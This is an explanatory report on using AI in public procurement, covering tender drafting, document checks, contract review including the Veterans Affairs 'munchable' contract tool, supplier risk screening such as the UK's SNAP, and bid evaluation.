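None of these evaluations followed officials or firms to see whether they changed their methods after the switch. The argument that abuse moves elsewhere rests on incentives and gaps in what the platforms cover. It is a strong argument, but the amount of abuse that moves is unknown.

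### Which lessons apply to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that automating one step protects only that step. A city could compare prices with flawless software and still get a rigged result if the specification was written to favor one firm. The Indian and Indonesian results also suggest looking for AI uses that let more firms compete. Only about 5% of EU contracts go directly to a firm in another country, and the European Court of Auditors recommended AI as a way around language barriers. Good translation would work much as online notices did, by reaching firms that could do the job but had been shut out, though a mistranslated requirement could cause a foreign caterer to lose the contract.

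The comparison between e-procurement platforms and LLMs fails because the software behaves differently. A platform follows fixed rules, and an official can't get it to unseal a price early. An LLM's answer can change with the wording of the question or the version of the model. An official who asks it for the weaknesses of one bid and the strengths of another will probably get a convincing list of each. The official then still has the discretion that a platform would have removed, and uses it through instructions that perhaps nobody else will see.

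LLMs, however, can work on the steps that e-procurement did not change. A fixed-rule program could have found the suspicious pattern in Uttar Pradesh by counting bids and disqualifications. Later tools use machine learning to look for subtler signs of risk in the same kind of data. But counting can't show whether a particular contractor lacked the equipment for the job. Someone has to compare the bid with the requirements, and an LLM can help. It can also misread the bid, so this use could expose unfair disqualifications or supply plausible reasons for them.

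Governments could evaluate AI as Lewis-Faupel and colleagues evaluated e-procurement, by introducing a tool in some offices before others and comparing the quality of what they buy. Keeping the two groups separate would be harder with AI. An Indian road department without a platform had to use paper, but an official in an office without an approved AI tool can still open a chatbot. If many did so, the two groups would differ less in their use of AI than the records showed, and the study would underestimate AI's effects, good or bad.

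## Can AI draft tender documents and review contracts without weakening the rules?

AI can write a plausible tender document in minutes, and it can pull dates, fees and names out of legal papers with few errors. It is much less reliable at judging whether a requirement shuts out competitors without good reason. Drafting tools also take much of their wording from earlier tenders, so an old restriction can pass into a new document without anyone deciding to keep it. Governments have published many descriptions of these tools but few measurements of how well they work, and no one running the drafting pilots described here has reported whether the tenders attracted more bidders.

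### How a drafting tool works

A general chatbot that writes a tender from a short request will guess the missing details. A purpose-built tool can reduce this guessing with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant text and passes it to an LLM along with the request.

*A Large Language Model-based Framework for Semi-Structured Tender Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao and Li, 2024) describes a system of this kind, built on 1,406 tender documents for medical purchases. If a hospital wants to buy influenza tests, the software compares the project name and other details with the same fields in old tenders, checking for both matching words and similar meanings. It then compares the hospital's shopping list with the list in each old tender, item by item, and uses the closest tender as the template.

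The template has tags for details that change from one purchase to the next, such as the buyer's name, the deadline and the qualifications bidders need. An LLM identifies which details are missing, prompts the official for them, and fills in the tags once it has them all. If the official has no list of items to buy, the software searches a network of about 4,500 products and related terms from past tenders and suggests items.

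A tool can also use clauses that the authority's lawyers have approved, for instance on payment or data protection. It should copy these word for word and use the LLM only to write what is specific to the purchase. Finally, a program checks the draft against a list of required clauses and reports any that are missing. A fixed-rule program can do this if every approved clause has a label. If officials may reword the clauses, the check needs an LLM, and its result is an estimate.

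A control unit in the government of Brazil's Federal District loaded six legal instruments into its AI procurement assistant, according to *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026). They include a 2023 decree that applies the national procurement law in the district and a 2024 decree that updates the district's rules. Someone has to add each later update, or the assistant will keep giving advice based on the old rules.

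Beriro, in *AI and procurement*, warned British authorities to be especially careful with AI drafts under the Procurement Act 2023 because the tools had no practical data on the new law. That gap has probably narrowed as authorities have used the Act, but every reform creates a new one. Old templates also go out of date, so an American draft modelled on a 2024 solicitation may cite FAR sections that the current rewrite has moved or deleted.

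Zhao and Li scored each draft by its similarity to the tender that the procurement team had provided for the same project. Their full system scored 77.7 out of 100, against 12.6 for the same LLM working alone. But similarity is a poor measure of quality. The score fell only to 76.5 when they removed the step that fills in the template, and only to 73.5 when they replaced the closest old tender with a random one, so most of it must come from text that nearly all these medical tenders share.

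If the official document contained a clause that only one supplier could meet, a draft would also score higher for repeating it. The design includes a step that compares the old tender with current policies, but Zhao and Li's tests don't measure whether that step works.

### What the pilots have measured

The main European drafting pilot belongs to GovTech4All, a consortium that has grown to 32 organisations in 20 countries, according to Interoperable Europe, the EU's initiative for cooperation on digital public services. The pilot's partners are Iceland's Financial Management Authority, Malta's information technology agency and GovMind, a German company. Interoperable Europe's *Simple Intelligent Procurement* describes a tool that uses generative AI to write tender documents and includes a searchable database of innovative products.

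The pilot's performance indicators include 30% less time per procurement, 20% more participation by small firms, and 80% of users satisfied with transparency. These appear to be targets, not results. In June 2026 Iceland's Financial Management Authority (2026) reported "positive results in testing" but gave no figures. It described AI as highly effective support for specialists but not a replacement for them.

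The target for small firms is the most useful of these because it concerns competition rather than convenience. To test it, the partners would have to compare AI-drafted tenders with similar ones that officials wrote without AI. The product database could help by showing officials solutions they hadn't heard of, but an official who drafts with one firm's product page open may end up describing that product.

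The US city of Tempe, Arizona, piloted KaizenIQ Solicitation Builder, which generates descriptions of the work, evaluation criteria and qualification questions. Murray City, Utah, tried generative AI for requests for proposals (RFPs), a common American form of tender document. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, Murray City staff first used it as a second reader and to help departments define what they needed. *Generative AI is speeding procurement, but not without risks* (2024), an article listed by NASPO, described Murray City and Idaho as having early success. The published accounts of Tempe and Murray City contain aims and impressions but no measured results.

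Tempe's tool covers the riskier part of the document. Qualification questions decide who can bid and evaluation criteria influence who wins, while a clumsy description of the work may only prompt questions from suppliers. Beriro, a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson, advises particular caution with AI-written criteria, questions and scoring methods because they may not match what the authority needs or can score.

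Software can find some of these mismatches. In April 2026, the procurement software vendor Euna Solutions launched a feature that checks draft RFPs for ambiguity, conflicting criteria and differences between the criteria and the information requested, according to Smart Cities Dive. If the city in the school-meals example offered 20 points for reliable delivery but never asked caterers for their delivery records, evaluators would have nothing to score. If a program catches this before publication, the city doesn't have to correct the tender while caterers are writing bids.

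The most concrete figure for time saved comes from a Latvian pilot. *Public Procurement in Age of AI* reports that AI could cut the time to draft a specification from two hours to 30 minutes. The saving disappears if an official needs 90 minutes to check the draft.

Drafting is a sensible place to look for time savings. In a project that asked American agencies to track their time, writing the scope and specifications was typically the longest step, according to PlanetBids, another software vendor. PlanetBids attributes much of this work to departments that request a purchase with a brand name or a very narrow list of requirements, as they often do. Procurement staff then have to go back and forth with them until the specification is acceptable. An LLM can turn the same narrow list into a polished specification at once, but this would save time by skipping the discussion in which somebody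 might have asked why the list was so narrow.

### When the last tender describes the current supplier

Suppose the invented city's school-meals contract is ending and it needs a new tender. The current caterer delivers food in its own six-compartment tray. Four years ago an official copied the tray's measurements from the caterer's catalogue. The drafting tool finds that tender, treats it as the closest match and produces this clause:

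> Meals shall arrive chilled in sealed six-compartment trays measuring 340 × 255 mm, compatible with the heating trolleys in use at the schools.

A rival caterer packs its meals in standard containers of 325 × 265 mm. Its food may be cheaper and healthier, but the caterer can't meet the specification without buying new packaging machinery. The current caterer owns the trolleys and will take them when the contract ends. No old tender mentions this, so the information isn't available to the tool.

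A neutral version describes what the children need:

> Hot dishes must be at least 65 °C when served. Meals for children with allergies must be sealed separately and labelled. Suppliers may use any safe container and must provide any equipment that the schools need to heat it.

The current caterer still has an advantage because it already owns suitable trolleys and can leave the cost of buying them out of its price. This is an ordinary benefit of experience, and the rival can now at least compete.

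The original clause names no brand, but that doesn't make it lawful. Article 42 of the EU directive also requires specifications to give firms equal access and not to create unjustified obstacles to competition. The checks that a city might run would give very different results:

| Check | Result for the tray clause |
|---|---|
| Search for brand names | Passes, because it contains none |
| Comparison with required clauses | Passes, because nothing is missing |
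| Similarity to earlier tenders | Scores highly, because it comes from one |
| Comparison with the current supplier's catalogue | Raises an alarm: the measurements match one product |
| Questions to other caterers | Raise an alarm: they use different containers |
| Asking the schools why they need this tray | Finds no reason except habit |

The catalogue comparison is probably the easiest check that would catch the problem. An LLM could list every measurement and feature in the draft and look for a product that matches them all. A match doesn't prove favouritism, because the schools might own ovens that take only this tray, so somebody still has to ask them. EU law also lets the city consult other caterers before the tender, as long as the consultation doesn't distort competition.

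The city could also act earlier, when the tool chooses its template. If the archive recorded how many bids each tender received, the tool could warn officials about templates that had drawn only one. The warning would appear often, because single bidding is common in the EU, and many of the cases would reflect a small market rather than a bad specification. But the warning would require no judgement from the software, and it would direct officials to the clauses most worth rereading.

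### How well LLMs check a draft

Restrictive requirements can look ordinary. When Latvia's Supreme Court wanted new search software, it required specialists on the supplier's team to have worked on at least one AI project. In August 2025 the review commission of the Procurement Monitoring Bureau found the specialist requirements excessive, according to the law firm Sorainen. The commission saw no objective reason to demand AI experience from specialists who would have little to do with the AI. To reach that conclusion, a reviewer has to work out what each specialist would do on the project.

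Researchers at the University of Latvia have built a prototype for reviewing tender documents for the Central Finance and Contracting Agency, which oversees purchases in EU-funded projects. Such a review often takes two specialists several days, according to ECM Connection's *Latvian Scientists Create A Tool For More Efficient Public Procurement Evaluation* (2026). The prototype splits the tender rules and the draft contract into segments, links them to the procurement law, and answers several dozen set questions, including whether the documents restrict competition without justification.

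The tool's accuracy was about 71% overall and 78% on yes/no questions, according to the Latvian Council of Science's *Mākslīgā intelekta metožu piemērotības analīze Eiropas Savienības fondu projektu jomā* (2025). The foreign experts who evaluated the project considered this acceptable for a prototype but too low for real use. The tool handled simple questions well but had trouble with double negatives and incomplete information.

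Even 78% may overstate how well the tool works. Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right on average, and if most tenders comply with most rules, a program that always reported compliance would get more than half right while finding no violations. To judge the tool, an authority would need to know how many restrictive requirements it missed.

The agency's director was more optimistic, saying in an account ECM Connection reprinted from Labs of Latvia that the system can handle about 70% of the review questions at the first stage. That would be very useful if the agency knew which questions those were. But if the tool answers 40 questions with 71% accuracy, about 12 answers will be wrong, and a specialist may have to check all 40 to find them. The agency would need accuracy figures for each question before it could safely leave any of them to the software.

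The way an LLM receives documents also affects how well it checks them. Araujo, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran 736 checks on 50 tender notices, comparing models that could take in very long texts with two kinds of system that searched for relevant passages. The long-text models were better at confirming that a notice met a requirement, while the search systems were more sensitive to possible omissions. Performance also depended strongly on the type of question, especially when the answer required interpretation or depended on evidence being absent. An authority could run a long-text model alongside a search system and have an official review the cases where they disagree, but the two would sometimes make the same mistake, which this review would miss.

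A narrow check is easier to get right. The US General Services Administration (GSA) has a tool for Section 508, the law that requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. The tool picks out solicitations for information technology and checks whether they include adequate accessibility requirements. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a buyer's time. Failing to pick out a relevant solicitation is worse, because the tool then never checks it. For example, a contract to run a car park might include a payment app that nobody thought of as technology.

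LLMs can also look for plain mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in financial documents, includes a contract that cites investment regulations for its definition of medical insurance instead of the Social Insurance Law. Another example allows 180 hours, rather than 180 days, for a drinking-water project. A third bars buyers from imposing unreasonable conditions on the winning bidder "except in special circumstances". A simple program could flag the 180 hours, but the third error is harder to spot because lawful clauses often contain exceptions. This exception would let a buyer make improper demands before signing.

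In the most demanding test, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three LLMs in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides procurement disputes. The team had the same time limits as human candidates and could not correct the answers, which the official jury marked.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a small Polish model) |
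|---|---|---|---|
| 50 multiple-choice questions | 74% | 40% | 70% |
| Written judgment (pass mark 50 out of 100) | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Marks within the judgment for legal provisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude's 40% is misleadingly low, because limits on how fast the team could query the model left time for only 30 answers, of which 20 were right. The jury was still unimpressed and suggested that a person with the full text of the law would have scored perfectly. In the written part, the models could search a library of statutes and past rulings, which the human candidates could not. The models still cited articles that don't exist or applied real ones to the wrong point.

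Karp and colleagues then had another LLM, GPT-4o, mark the same three judgments. It gave GPT-4.1 a total of 88 and Claude 90, and gave each of the three models 28 of the 30 marks for legal provisions, where the jury had given none.

Given that result, a drafting tool that uses another LLM as its final check could approve a draft that cites imaginary law. A fixed-rule program that looks up every cited article in an official database would catch those citations more reliably, though a lawyer would still have to find real articles that don't apply. The models tested on the Polish exam date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But an authority that uses an LLM to grade them may see improvement that a jury of lawyers would not.

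### How contract review works

To check a contract the city has signed, a review tool first converts the PDF to text. An LLM then extracts details such as the price, end date, notice period and each side's duties, and puts them in a table. A fixed-rule program compares the table with the city's policies, and an official looks at the exceptions.

Suppose the contract for the northern schools renews automatically on 31 August unless the city gives 90 days' notice. The LLM should extract the renewal date and the notice period, and an ordinary program should then calculate the deadline, which is 2 June. If the contract also offers 2% off any invoice paid within ten days, the program can flag a €15,000 invoice when it arrives, because prompt payment would save €300.

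Karp and colleagues used an LLM and ordinary software to check whether Polish appeals met the formal requirements. The LLM extracted the facts, and the software calculated the deadline and selected sentences that people had written in advance. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 averaged about 98% accuracy for details such as dates, fees and the number of parties, and got 97% of the start dates right. At that rate, a city with 1,000 contracts would have about 30 wrong start dates, so officials should confirm any date on which much money depends.

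San Antonio's pilot applies the method to renewal dates and payment terms and tests whether contracts follow city policy. Roughly $135,000 in missed savings prompted the pilot. To learn whether the tool recovers any of that money, the city would have to compare the discounts it claims with and without the software, then subtract the cost of the software and the extra checking.

Entering a contract's data by hand takes GSA staff 45 to 60 minutes, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. The agency is trying to save that time with a tool called ASSIST Auto Copy and Summarize, which automates the work. This is a reasonable use if somebody checks the important fields against the original contract. Amended contracts need the most care, because the price on the first page may have changed several times since.

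### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The best-documented failure of AI contract review happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care. He started on 17 March and wrote a contract-review tool the next day, with help from AI. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

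The tool used an LLM to extract details from each contract and then decide whether it was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the VA could cancel. In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that other OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

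The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it extracted an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were in USASpending, a public database. Even without the database, a short program could have flagged that more than a thousand contracts had exactly the same value and totaled about $37 billion.

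The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as munchable. Lavingia's main instruction was to spare those that directly supported patient care, but he gave the model little information about how the VA works. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patients. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, it found no information and entered "not found" in every field. It still marked the contract for cancellation, on the assumption that it was for administrative support.

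The instructions favoured cancellation in other ways too. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because Lavingia had listed their tasks as easy for VA staff to take over, although he acknowledged that the department had a hiring freeze. According to ProPublica, the clarifications he added to correct earlier mistakes all dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said the department was examining all 76,000 of its contracts. He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services for veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia accepted that the code had made mistakes but said that VA staff later corrected them and that the VA cancelled no contract without human review.

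It is unclear how thorough that review was. Staff told ProPublica that earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, DOGE had sometimes given them only hours to defend a contract. One email limited the justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words, which is hardly enough to explain why a hospital needs a particular laboratory service. The reporting doesn't establish whether reviewers had more time or space once the AI list existed. If they didn't, they could not have corrected many of its errors.

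The evidence of the tool's effect is much weaker than the evidence of its flaws. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the munchable list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but officials might have cancelled some of them anyway. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total, while Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655. ProPublica reported that lawmakers complained the department's lists were incomplete and inaccurate. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

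The VA had not disclosed that AI helped choose which contracts to cancel, according to the journalism network GIJN. Suppliers that lost contracts therefore had no reason to ask whether a model had read past the opening pages. Nobody outside the VA can say how many of the 655 cancellations began with the tool.

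## Can AI screen suppliers without excluding lawful bidders?

AI can find a barred firm behind a new name or a chain of holding companies that a simple name search would miss. It will also flag lawful suppliers, probably more of them than guilty ones, because few suppliers have done anything that justifies exclusion. Screening is therefore defensible if a flag leads to a check and the supplier can respond, but not if the flag alone excludes the bidder. Two prominent government projects, the UK's SNAP platform and the vendor risk profiles of the US General Services Administration (GSA), have no published error rates, and there is little evidence that either is routinely used in awarding contracts.

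### What a buyer may check, and what it owes the supplier

A buyer needs to know whether a supplier has done something that disqualifies it and whether it can do the job. Under Article 57 of the EU directive, buyers must exclude a firm convicted of certain crimes. They must also exclude a firm that a final ruling has found to owe taxes or social security contributions, until it pays or agrees to pay. They may exclude a firm on other grounds, including bankruptcy and serious misrepresentation.

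These grounds for exclusion expire. Unless a court sets its own period, a conviction can exclude a firm for at most five years, and an optional ground can exclude it for at most three years after the event. A program can easily check these limits if someone has recorded the dates.

Article 58 lets an authority test a bidder's ability only by requiring a suitable registration or licence, adequate finances and adequate technical capacity. The authority must keep these requirements proportionate and state them in the notice. "A risk score below 40" fits none of these categories, so a city can't make it a condition of bidding.

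Bidders normally start by declaring that no exclusion ground applies to them, and only the likely winner has to produce certificates. This saves paperwork, but a dishonest firm can sign a false declaration, and a busy official may check only the name on the bid.

A supplier can't use its right to show that it has reformed if it doesn't know what the authority holds against it. In the RTS infra case (2021), a Belgian authority had excluded two firms from a roadworks tender for misconduct in earlier contracts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authority could not reject firms for failing to volunteer evidence of reform when neither national law nor the tender documents required it. If an authority finds the evidence of reform insufficient, it must give the firm its reasons. In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 likewise requires an authority to give a supplier a reasonable opportunity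 to make its case before deciding that an exclusion ground applies.

In the United States, a contracting officer decides before each award whether the firm is "responsible", a judgment that covers its finances, ability and integrity. If the officer rejects a small business on this ground, the Small Business Administration can assess the firm independently and overrule the officer. Debarment, a separate and more serious step, bars a firm from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. The debarring official must notify the firm and normally gives it 30 days to respond, but the firm usually can't win new contracts in the meantime.

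### How matching, mapping and scoring work

Suppose a caterer called Aster Foods bids to supply the school meals, and the city wants to know whether anyone who owns or runs it also ran a caterer convicted of bribery. The software must first work out which records refer to the same person or company, a task called entity resolution. It standardises the records, so that "Ltd" and "Limited" count as the same word, and then compares names, addresses and dates of birth. It treats records that match closely as the same person or company and records that clearly differ as separate ones. A well-designed system sends doubtful cases to an official.

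A shared name alone is poor evidence that two directors are the same person. If 1,200 other company directors share the name of the convicted caterer's director, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, about two of them will also share her month and year of birth by chance (1,200 ÷ 600 months). Using the full birth date reduces the expected number of chance matches to about 0.07.

This is why SNAP (Single Network Analytics Platform) uses more than the public company register. According to the Cabinet Office's *Single Network Analytics Platform (SNAP) Privacy Notice*, the platform's data include directors' full dates of birth and home addresses, sanctions lists, insolvency notices, crime flags from the National Crime Agency, and a database of leaked offshore records.

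The software then draws a map in which people and companies are points and shared directors, owners or addresses are the lines between them. If the convicted caterer's director now controls Aster Foods, the map can show it even though Aster has a clean record. But if every company has links to ten others, Aster could have ten neighbours and another 90 companies two steps away, and a bad record at one of those 100 would mean very little. Many small firms share an address only because they use the same accountant.

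Finally, the tool turns its findings into a score. The points below are invented, but they show how a score can go wrong even if every record is accurate:

| Finding about Aster Foods | Points | Exclusion ground in itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant until last year | 20 | No |
| Same address as a bankrupt firm | 15 | No |
| Owner appears in leaked offshore records | 10 | No |
| **Total (flag at 40)** | **45** | **No** |

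Aster may have been set up early to reserve its name, and owning an offshore company is legal. The total score could justify asking Aster a few questions, but three lawful facts are not a legal reason to exclude it, however many points they add up to.

A link between two bidders isn't enough to exclude them either. In the Assitur case (2009), the Court of Justice considered an Italian rule that automatically excluded companies from a tender if one controlled another that was also bidding. The court ruled that such companies must have a chance to show that the relationship didn't influence their bids. An AI tool that excluded both firms as soon as it found a common owner would deny them that chance.

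### Why manual checks are not enough

Some of the law now depends on ownership that officials can't see from a bid. Since 2022, EU sanctions have barred authorities from awarding most larger contracts to firms that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by a Russian company. Suppose one holding company owns 30% of Aster and another owns 25%. If the same Russian company wholly owns both, it indirectly owns 55% of Aster, and the city can't award Aster the contract. To find this by hand, an official would have to trace the owners of both holding companies, perhaps through registers in two countries and two languages.

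Starting a new company is also a simple way to escape an old record. The UK government's *“Criminals should be aware” says Minister* (2024) announced an AI project to find people who register and bankrupt one company after another to avoid paying debts, a practice called phoenixing. Each new company passes a name search because it has no history, so finding the pattern requires connecting the companies through the people who run them.

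The GSA has used AI tools in this way before letting companies onto its schedule, a catalogue of pre-approved suppliers. According to Federal News Network's *GSA, CISA turning to AI tools, standards*, the tools look for foreign ownership, subsidiaries and affiliates, and for telecom equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE that US law prohibits. The agency's supply-chain work produced about 20 findings in a year, which helped bring companies into compliance. Nnake Nweke, who directed the work, said such problems were easier to fix before a company had a contract. Fixing them early also helps suppliers, since a firm that replaces a banned router can still compete. The number of findings doesn't show how accurate the tools are, because it leaves out how many companies the GSA checked and how many flags were wrong.

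### What is known about SNAP and the GSA's risk profiles

The UK's Public Sector Fraud Authority launched SNAP in 2023 with the technology firm Quantexa. In March 2024 the authority added records of 18,000 sanctioned people and organisations, 1,000 World Bank debarments and 647,000 dormant companies, according to the UK government. Dormant companies therefore made up 97% of the new records. These records help spot contradictions, such as a company with no income that claims five years of catering experience, but being dormant is not misconduct.

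The other lists also need interpretation. A firm on the World Bank's debarment list can't win the bank's contracts. The listing isn't itself an exclusion ground in the EU directive, but the conduct behind it may be. Five development banks, including the World Bank, enforce each other's debarments, so one case of fraud can appear on several lists, and a tool that adds points for each listing would count it repeatedly. A tool that uses an old copy of a list can also make mistakes. According to Mondaq, a state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific came off the World Bank's sanctions in June 2025 after overhauling its compliance, but a tool with an outdated list would still mark the company down.

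The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) reports that four of the more than 400 central government bodies in England were using SNAP in June 2025, although many of the others may be too small to benefit. It cost each user between £25,000 and £75,000 a year. A simpler tool called Spotlight, which checks whether companies and charities are eligible for grants and contracts, had 20 users.

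The savings associated with SNAP mostly come from work other than screening bidders. The fraud authority reported that its analytics had saved around £268 million by March 2023, for example by identifying companies that were dissolving fraudulently to avoid repaying Covid-19 loans. SNAP grew out of that work. The National Audit Office classed SNAP as a tool for detecting fraud after the event rather than preventing it, and didn't verify the savings that public bodies reported.

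Later evidence is no stronger. In its annual report for 2024–25, the Public Sector Fraud Authority (2026) described technical trials with three public bodies and said it was still exploring how far SNAP could work outside Covid-19 loans. The report's table of £480 million in audited benefits has no entry for SNAP. DESNZ (2025), the UK's energy department, published a notice in July 2025 that it would use SNAP to assess organisations, but has since withdrawn the notice and deleted the personal data it collected. The government still wants a successor, and the Cabinet Office's *Single Network Analytics Platform (SNAP) 2.0* describes a contract of up to four years, worth up to £3 million a year.

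The status of the American tool is even less certain. The Open Contracting Partnership says the General Services Administration (GSA) uses AI to create "dynamic" risk profiles, which let buyers evaluate suppliers continuously instead of once. But the closest match in the GSA's own inventory, updated in March 2026, is a system for predicting supply and vendor risks that is listed as "pre-deployment". The system is meant to cover procurement fraud, financial and geopolitical risks, and compliance with rules such as the Buy American Act. A single score for such different problems would be hard for a supplier to answer, because it wouldn't identify the specific concern, such as a subsidiary that sells a banned camera.

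### What 95% accuracy means for suppliers

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 suppliers, and there are valid grounds to exclude 1% of them. The tool correctly classifies 95% of those firms and 95% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid exclusion ground | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No exclusion ground | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **590** | **9,410** | **10,000** |

Of the 590 flags, 95 are correct, or about 16%. The tool wrongly flags a small share of lawful firms, but lawful firms outnumber unlawful ones 99 to 1. Even if the tool were right 99% of the time, half its flags would be wrong. If only 0.1% of suppliers had a valid ground for exclusion and the tool were 95% accurate, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

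The tool is still valuable if officials use it to prompt checks. If each check takes two hours, they would spend 1,180 hours on the flagged firms instead of 20,000 on all of them, and would find 95 of the 100 firms they were looking for. They should also check some unflagged firms, partly to estimate how many the tool misses.

Human review reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If officials trusted the score, they would wrongly exclude about 495 firms. If they reviewed the flagged firms and were also right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the tool's, they would wrongly exclude about 25 and correctly exclude about 90. The supplier's answer still matters because the firm may be the only party that knows its director is a different David Smith.

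If the tool automatically excluded every supplier it flagged, it would remove five lawful firms for every unlawful one. In a tender with three lawful bidders, the chance of losing at least one would be about 14%, assuming the errors were independent. Many EU tenders already draw too few bidders to lose one.

The 95% in this example is an assumption, because the published accounts of SNAP and the GSA system give no real figure. A related British check shows why a mismatch alone doesn't establish fraud. The Department for Education pays training firms only for apprentices who have jobs, so it compared more than 250,000 new apprenticeships with tax records. According to the National Audit Office, the department is doing further work on 7% of them, or at least 17,500, to learn whether fraud, error or a data mismatch explains why the tax records didn't confirm the job.

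The company register that SNAP relies on has similar problems. Companies House traditionally didn't verify the information companies gave it, and a parliamentary committee concluded in 2023 that errors and fake entries undermined the register. Since March 2024 the registrar has had the power to question information and remove false entries, so the data should be improving.

Authorities also need staff to investigate flags. A backlog of alerts about past payments lets wrong payments continue, but a backlog during a tender hurts the flagged supplier, because the authority may choose another firm before anyone resolves the flag. An authority that can't investigate 590 flags should raise the threshold for flagging a firm and accept that it will miss more unlawful firms, rather than let unresolved flags affect who wins the contract.

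### When a score becomes an unofficial ban

A supplier can challenge a formal decision to exclude it, but a high risk score may hurt its chances without producing a decision it can challenge. An official who sees the score might not invite the firm to a small tender, or might read its bid more sceptically and give it two points fewer for reliability, in which case the firm learns only that another bidder scored higher.

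A wrong match stays in the database until someone corrects it, so the same lawful firms would be falsely flagged in every tender rather than at random. A shared platform would spread the mistake to every authority that used it, including those that had never dealt with the firm. A bad record in a national system could therefore harm a supplier more than a careless official in one office, because the supplier could lose most of its public work.

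American courts already call this de facto debarment. In Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense (1980), a company that supplied US military bases lost contracts because officials had concluded, from an audit it didn't know about, that it lacked integrity. The appeals court held that the government must give a firm notice of the charges and an opportunity to respond before effectively barring it from government work on such grounds. But a firm can't prove a pattern of refusals until it discovers one, which is difficult if each refusal has a different official explanation.

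No court appears to have ruled on a case in which SNAP or the GSA's system wrongly flagged a supplier. The tools may have done little harm, especially since so few bodies use them, but a supplier is also unlikely to sue over a score it has never seen. The National Audit Office found that most of the British government's anti-fraud tools had not complied with a mandatory standard for publishing information about algorithms. Computer Weekly reported that the public register contained 125 records in March 2026, only 11 of which mentioned fraud.

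Officials fear that more openness would help fraudsters avoid detection. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the scoring formula secret, but a weak one for hiding the fact behind a particular flag. If an authority says, "We believe your director ran a company that the World Bank debarred in 2022," a fraudster learns little about the software, and an innocent director learns enough to prove a mistake. Crime intelligence is harder to share, because disclosing it could ruin an investigation. But an authority that can't reveal the reason for a flag can't give the supplier a fair chance to answer, so it should be very reluctant to exclude the supplier on that basis.

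The Cabinet Office says that authorised people consider all information from SNAP and that the platform makes no automated decisions with significant effects on individuals. It also lets people ask for corrections to their personal data. These protections are useful, but the director has the right to correction, not the company, and must know about an error before asking for it to be corrected.

UK law also restricts predictions about people. Under the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, data matching may not be used to look for patterns that suggest "nothing more than the individual's potential to commit fraud in the future". The Cabinet Office told the National Audit Office that this stops it from using records of people's past fraud to protect public money, or using SNAP's network map to find links between officials and suppliers. The restriction protects people from suspicion based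 only on a pattern, but it also rules out one of the best uses of a network map, finding an official whose relative owns the winning firm.

An authority can get most of the benefit of screening by treating a score as a reason to look for evidence. An official would identify the record behind the flag, confirm that it concerns the right firm and is still current, and decide whether it supports a legal ground for exclusion. If it does, the official would give the supplier the evidence and time to reply. If it doesn't, the official would close the flag, correct the shared record so that the next authority doesn't start with the same suspicion, and keep the score from the people who evaluate the bid.

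## Can AI help score bids when officials must apply published criteria themselves?

AI can do much of the checking around scoring, such as looking for missing forms and adding up points. Using it to summarize bids or list their strengths and weaknesses is riskier, because an official who relies on the LLM's text may judge that text instead of the bid. In experiments with research proposals, agreement between LLM and expert rankings ranged from slight to good. Several public bodies have tested, ordered or announced evaluation tools, but the official accounts give no accuracy figures, and none describes an LLM that sets the final scores.

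No U.S. federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Officials in both the United States and the EU must still compare bids by the criteria they published.

### Four kinds of help

The city buying school meals could ask an LLM to check forms, summarise bids, propose strengths and weaknesses, or propose scores. Each task leaves more of the judgement to the LLM than the one before.

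To check forms, software first converts each bid to text. An LLM then finds the documents the city asked for, even if a caterer has labelled its insurance certificate "Annex C", and a fixed-rule program checks dates and page limits. If the software misses the certificate, the caterer can point to the page.

But checking "compliance" often involves harder questions. *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) describes a grey zone between formal eligibility and merit, where somebody has to interpret the requirement. The city wants hot dishes to be at least 65 °C when served. Finding "65 °C" in a bid is easy, but it takes some knowledge of catering to judge whether the caterer's insulated boxes will keep lasagne that hot through 40 minutes of traffic.

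To summarize a bid, an LLM receives the bid and the award criteria and writes perhaps a page under each criterion. It must omit most of the bid, and no written rule determines which parts it keeps.

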